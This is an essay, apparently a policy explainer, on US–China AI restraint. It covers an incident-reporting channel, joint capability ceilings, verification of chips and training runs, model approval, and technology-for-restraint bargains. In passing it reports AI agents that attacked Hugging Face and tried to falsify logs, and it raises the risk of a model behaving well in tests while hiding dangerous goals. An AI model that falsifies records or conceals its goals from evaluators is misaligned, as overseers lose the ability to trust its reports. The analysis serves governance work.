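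In an example with invented numbers, AI agents from an American company shut down part of China's power grid, and Chinese officials initially think there is a 30 percent chance that Washington ordered it. They expect Washington to send a prompt warning after 80 percent of accidents, and a false one as cover for 20 percent of deliberate attacks. If a warning arrives, their estimate of the chance that the shutdown was deliberate falls to (0.3 × 0.2)/(0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8), or about 10 percent. If no warning arrives, it rises to about 63 percent.

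If an attacker would be just as likely to send the same warning, receiving it would leave the chance at 30 percent. The channel therefore has to carry evidence that is hard to fake, such as records of what the agents did. Even this may be difficult, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July tried to falsify logs.

Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on a threshold for reporting incidents to each other, and probably hire technical staff. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the threshold to be serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

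Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account with links to Chinese state media, proposes that the two countries go beyond a hotline. In Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, it calls for them to agree on what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control, set deadlines for reporting incidents and decide what happens to a side that fails to report. It argues that without reports there will be no record of cases from which to learn how the risk is changing.

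The channel's main connection to restraint is that a shared record of escapes and accidents could change what each government believes about the danger. Notifying a rival doesn't by itself slow anyone down. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can support. Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

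### Stopping together can favor either side

If the two countries negotiated a limit on capability, who gained from it would depend on its form. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and, without a limit, both countries would advance at the same speed. The table shows the gap a year later under each of three joint limits, measured in months of work at the speed before the limit.

| Joint limit | Gap after a year | Who is likely to object |
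|---|---|---|
| Both stop immediately | 7 months | China, which stays behind |
| Both work at half speed | 7 months, which China would now need 14 months to cover | China |
| Both stop at a ceiling that the United States will reach in two months | None, because China reaches it after nine months | The United States, which loses its lead |

Zhang's complaint about closing the frontier applies to the first limit but not the third. A common ceiling restrains the leader first, and the follower can keep working until it catches up. If the ceiling is low enough to be safe, total risk depends little on which country reaches it first, so the two governments could in principle bargain over relative position without giving up safety.

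Each country would also worry about what happens when the agreement ends. If both had been allowed to advance to a common ceiling, they would restart level, which is a dangerous position in several of the race models. If both had stopped immediately, the United States would restart with its lead and might have time to work on safety.

### Checking chips, data centers and training runs

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin School, examines how countries could check whether others are keeping to agreements on AI. Training the most capable models takes a lot of equipment, which makes it easier to monitor than most software development.

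Only a few factories can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could count what leaves them and record which data center each chip goes to. The more chips China makes for itself, the more access inspectors would need to Chinese factories. Large data centers are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city and need cooling equipment that satellites can see. Inspectors could estimate how much computing a building can do from its power supply, but they would learn little about what that computing is for.

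Inspectors would have to look inside a data center to find out whether it is training a forbidden model. One method is to limit the connections between groups of chips so that the groups can't work together on a very large training run. Another is to have the operator keep records of its work, and to rerun random pieces on a computer that both sides trust. If the results don't match, the records are false. Inspectors wouldn't have to repeat much of the work. If an operator falsified 5 percent of its records, checking 60 random pieces would expose it with a probability of 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent.

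Reinforcement learning makes compliance harder to check, because the model generates huge numbers of answers during training and much of that computing looks like ordinary service to customers. Using a finished model for AI research is hard to detect for the same reason. A foreign government would therefore find it much harder to check a required wait before such use, like the 60 to 90 days Amodei suggested, than a limit on the number of chips in a training run.

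Inspectors can also rerun work only on computers they know about. Suppose a country hides 10,000 of its million advanced chips. A training run that takes 100,000 chips three months would take the hidden chips 30 months, which gives the other side a long time to discover them. But if the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the country could wait a year for better methods and then get the same result in about 11 months, for a total of about 23 months.

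In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, each side gets 6 from mutual restraint, 8 from racing alone and 3 from a mutual race. If a side that cheats is caught in time with probability d, and both then race, cheating yields 8 − 5d on average. This is less than 6 when d is above 40 percent, so even inspections that miss half of all cheating could remove the reason to cheat. In a stag hunt, inspections would mainly reassure each side. A government that considers losing the race nearly as bad as extinction would still want a detection rate much higher than 40 percent before it relied on the agreement.

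### Why research is harder to check

A few people with a modest number of chips can develop better algorithms. They can describe a new method in a few pages and take it elsewhere from memory. Each government could prohibit publication, ask researchers to report violations and limit the computing power available for experiments, but neither could ever be confident that the other country had stopped looking for better algorithms.

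The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain faced a similar problem when they negotiated the nuclear test ban of 1963. They banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could largely detect from a distance, but left underground tests legal because they couldn't agree on the inspections needed to check them.

The United States and China could limit large training runs without restricting research. This would give them time to work out a stronger agreement, but they would have to keep tightening the limit as algorithms improved. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft halt treaty also tries to cover research, which makes it more complete but much harder to verify.

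### Approving a new model without giving away its secrets

A ceiling can't stay fixed forever if the two countries want the benefits of better AI. At some point a developer will claim that its next model is safe enough to exceed the ceiling, and someone will have to decide whether that is true. Carlsmith points out that approving the model may expose its secrets to the rival. To show that a model is safe, a developer may have to explain how it trained the model and let others examine it, which could help the rival build one.

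If each approval revealed methods worth two months of progress, a leader seven months ahead would be only one month ahead after three approvals. It would then have a reason to avoid seeking approval or to withhold the information inspectors needed most.

Neutral inspectors could examine the model in a secure building and report only whether it passed. Both governments would have to trust the inspectors, who would leave with valuable knowledge. The inspectors could instead test the model only from outside, by giving it tasks. That would protect its design, but a model that had learned to behave well in tests might pass while hiding dangerous goals.

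A country with a veto over its rival's models could also reject a safe one to hold the rival back, and vague safety standards would make this easy. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If these duties were the same in both countries, each government could check its own companies without a foreign inspector seeing the model, but each would have to trust the other's regulator.

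### Paying a follower to hold back

A leader may also be able to persuade a follower to restrain itself by offering technology in return. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. In a similar agreement on AI, the follower would give up one dangerous technology, such as self-improving systems, and the leader would share other technologies, such as AI for medicine or energy.

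This works only if the gap between the two countries is neither too small nor too large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the follower would gain 40 units from having the dangerous technology and the leader would lose 60 as a result, partly because of the added danger to both. The leader would lose another 6 from inspections. When the leader shares a technology, it loses as much as the follower gains, and it has 4 units' worth to share for each month it is ahead.

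| Gap | Chance that the follower could build it | Least the follower would accept | Most the leader would pay | What the leader has to share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 90% | 36 | 48 | 8 | No deal, because the leader has too little to offer |
| 7 months | 50% | 20 | 24 | 28 | Deal |
| 18 months | 10% | 4 | 0 | 72 | No deal, because the threat isn't worth paying to remove |

The follower will accept no less than 40 times its chance of success, and the leader will offer at most 60 times that chance, minus 6 for inspections. When the two are close, the follower gives up a great deal by holding back, and the leader has little that the follower lacks. If the follower is far behind, it gives up something it probably couldn't have built anyway.

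A seven-month gap falls in the middle of the range, but nobody knows where the real gap falls. McGuire observes that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so it would demand more in exchange for restraint. The small number of H200 orders suggests that China might not value second-best American chips very highly. The best chips would be the most attractive offer, but they would also help China build the technology it had promised to give up.

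The bargain leaves the United States free to build the dangerous technology. If each country's system carried an independent 20 percent risk of catastrophe, the bargain would lower the total risk from 36 to 20 percent, while banning both systems would eliminate it. China would also have to permanently forgo a technology that the United States could use against it. China would probably demand limits on how the United States used the technology, which would make the bargain more like joint restraint.

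### What to do before there is a deal

People who disagree about restraint also disagree about how to reach an agreement with China. Some would have the United States concede nothing until China signs. Others would have it slow down first as a signal. A third approach is to adopt only the limits that are worth having whatever China does.

| Measure | Concede nothing first | Signal restraint first | Adopt what helps anyway |
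|---|---|---|---|
| Make companies report serious incidents to their own government | Adopt it, since it costs almost no lead | Adopt it and share the reports | Adopt it |
| Limit the use of new models for AI research | Only if China does the same and inspectors can check | Adopt the limit for a short, fixed time | Wait as long as the developer's own testing requires |
| Cap the size of training runs | Only with inspections in place | Stop below the proposed cap and invite China to match | Stop if the next model looks too dangerous to its own maker |
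| Relax chip controls | Keep this as payment for a deal | Offer a small, reversible step | Decide separately from safety rules |

The case for conceding nothing is that a lead and control over chips are the main things the United States has to bargain with. The Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips on November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Xi still gave Trump an exceptionally warm welcome, and the Chinese account of the meeting pledged more cooperation on AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* also reports that China had threatened countermeasures. The tighter controls didn't prevent a friendly meeting, but China hasn't yet had to decide whether to accept a real limit under pressure. If neither government is willing to concede first, any deal will require them to act at the same time.

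One country can break that deadlock by publicly pledging to hold back if others do. Two months before the 1963 test ban treaty, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained. Negotiations had been going on for years, so the announcement doesn't deserve all the credit for the treaty. Other countries could also easily check whether the United States was keeping its pledge, whereas a foreign government can't easily tell whether an AI company has stopped training models.

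An American signal would therefore be more convincing if outside evaluators confirmed it. The signal would answer Ma's charge that companies only want others to slow down, but new chip controls in the same week would make it look like part of a plan to stay ahead. The United States could limit its loss by moving in small steps. For example, it could pause for one month and extend the pause only if China joined in. If China kept its speed, the United States would lose one month of lead, rather than the six it would lose in a six-month pause. The steps can't be much shorter than a month, because each side needs time to see what the other has done.

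Measures that help a country even if its rival doesn't adopt them require the least trust. A government benefits from knowing about accidents at its own companies, protecting their models against theft and keeping commanders in control of their weapons. Some of these measures also make a later agreement possible. Triolo's incident channel can't work until each country collects reports at home, and a government that has learned to audit its own data centers will find it easier to let others check the results.

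How much a government will restrain itself alone depends on how dangerous it thinks a new model is. If it expects only a slight risk, it will stop at testing and security, because slowing down further would give up some of its lead for little gain. A government that sees a high chance of losing control of the model has reason to hold it back for its own safety, even while the other country continues. Evidence of danger that both governments accept could therefore lead each to do more on its own, and the incident reports now under discussion are one way to gather that evidence.
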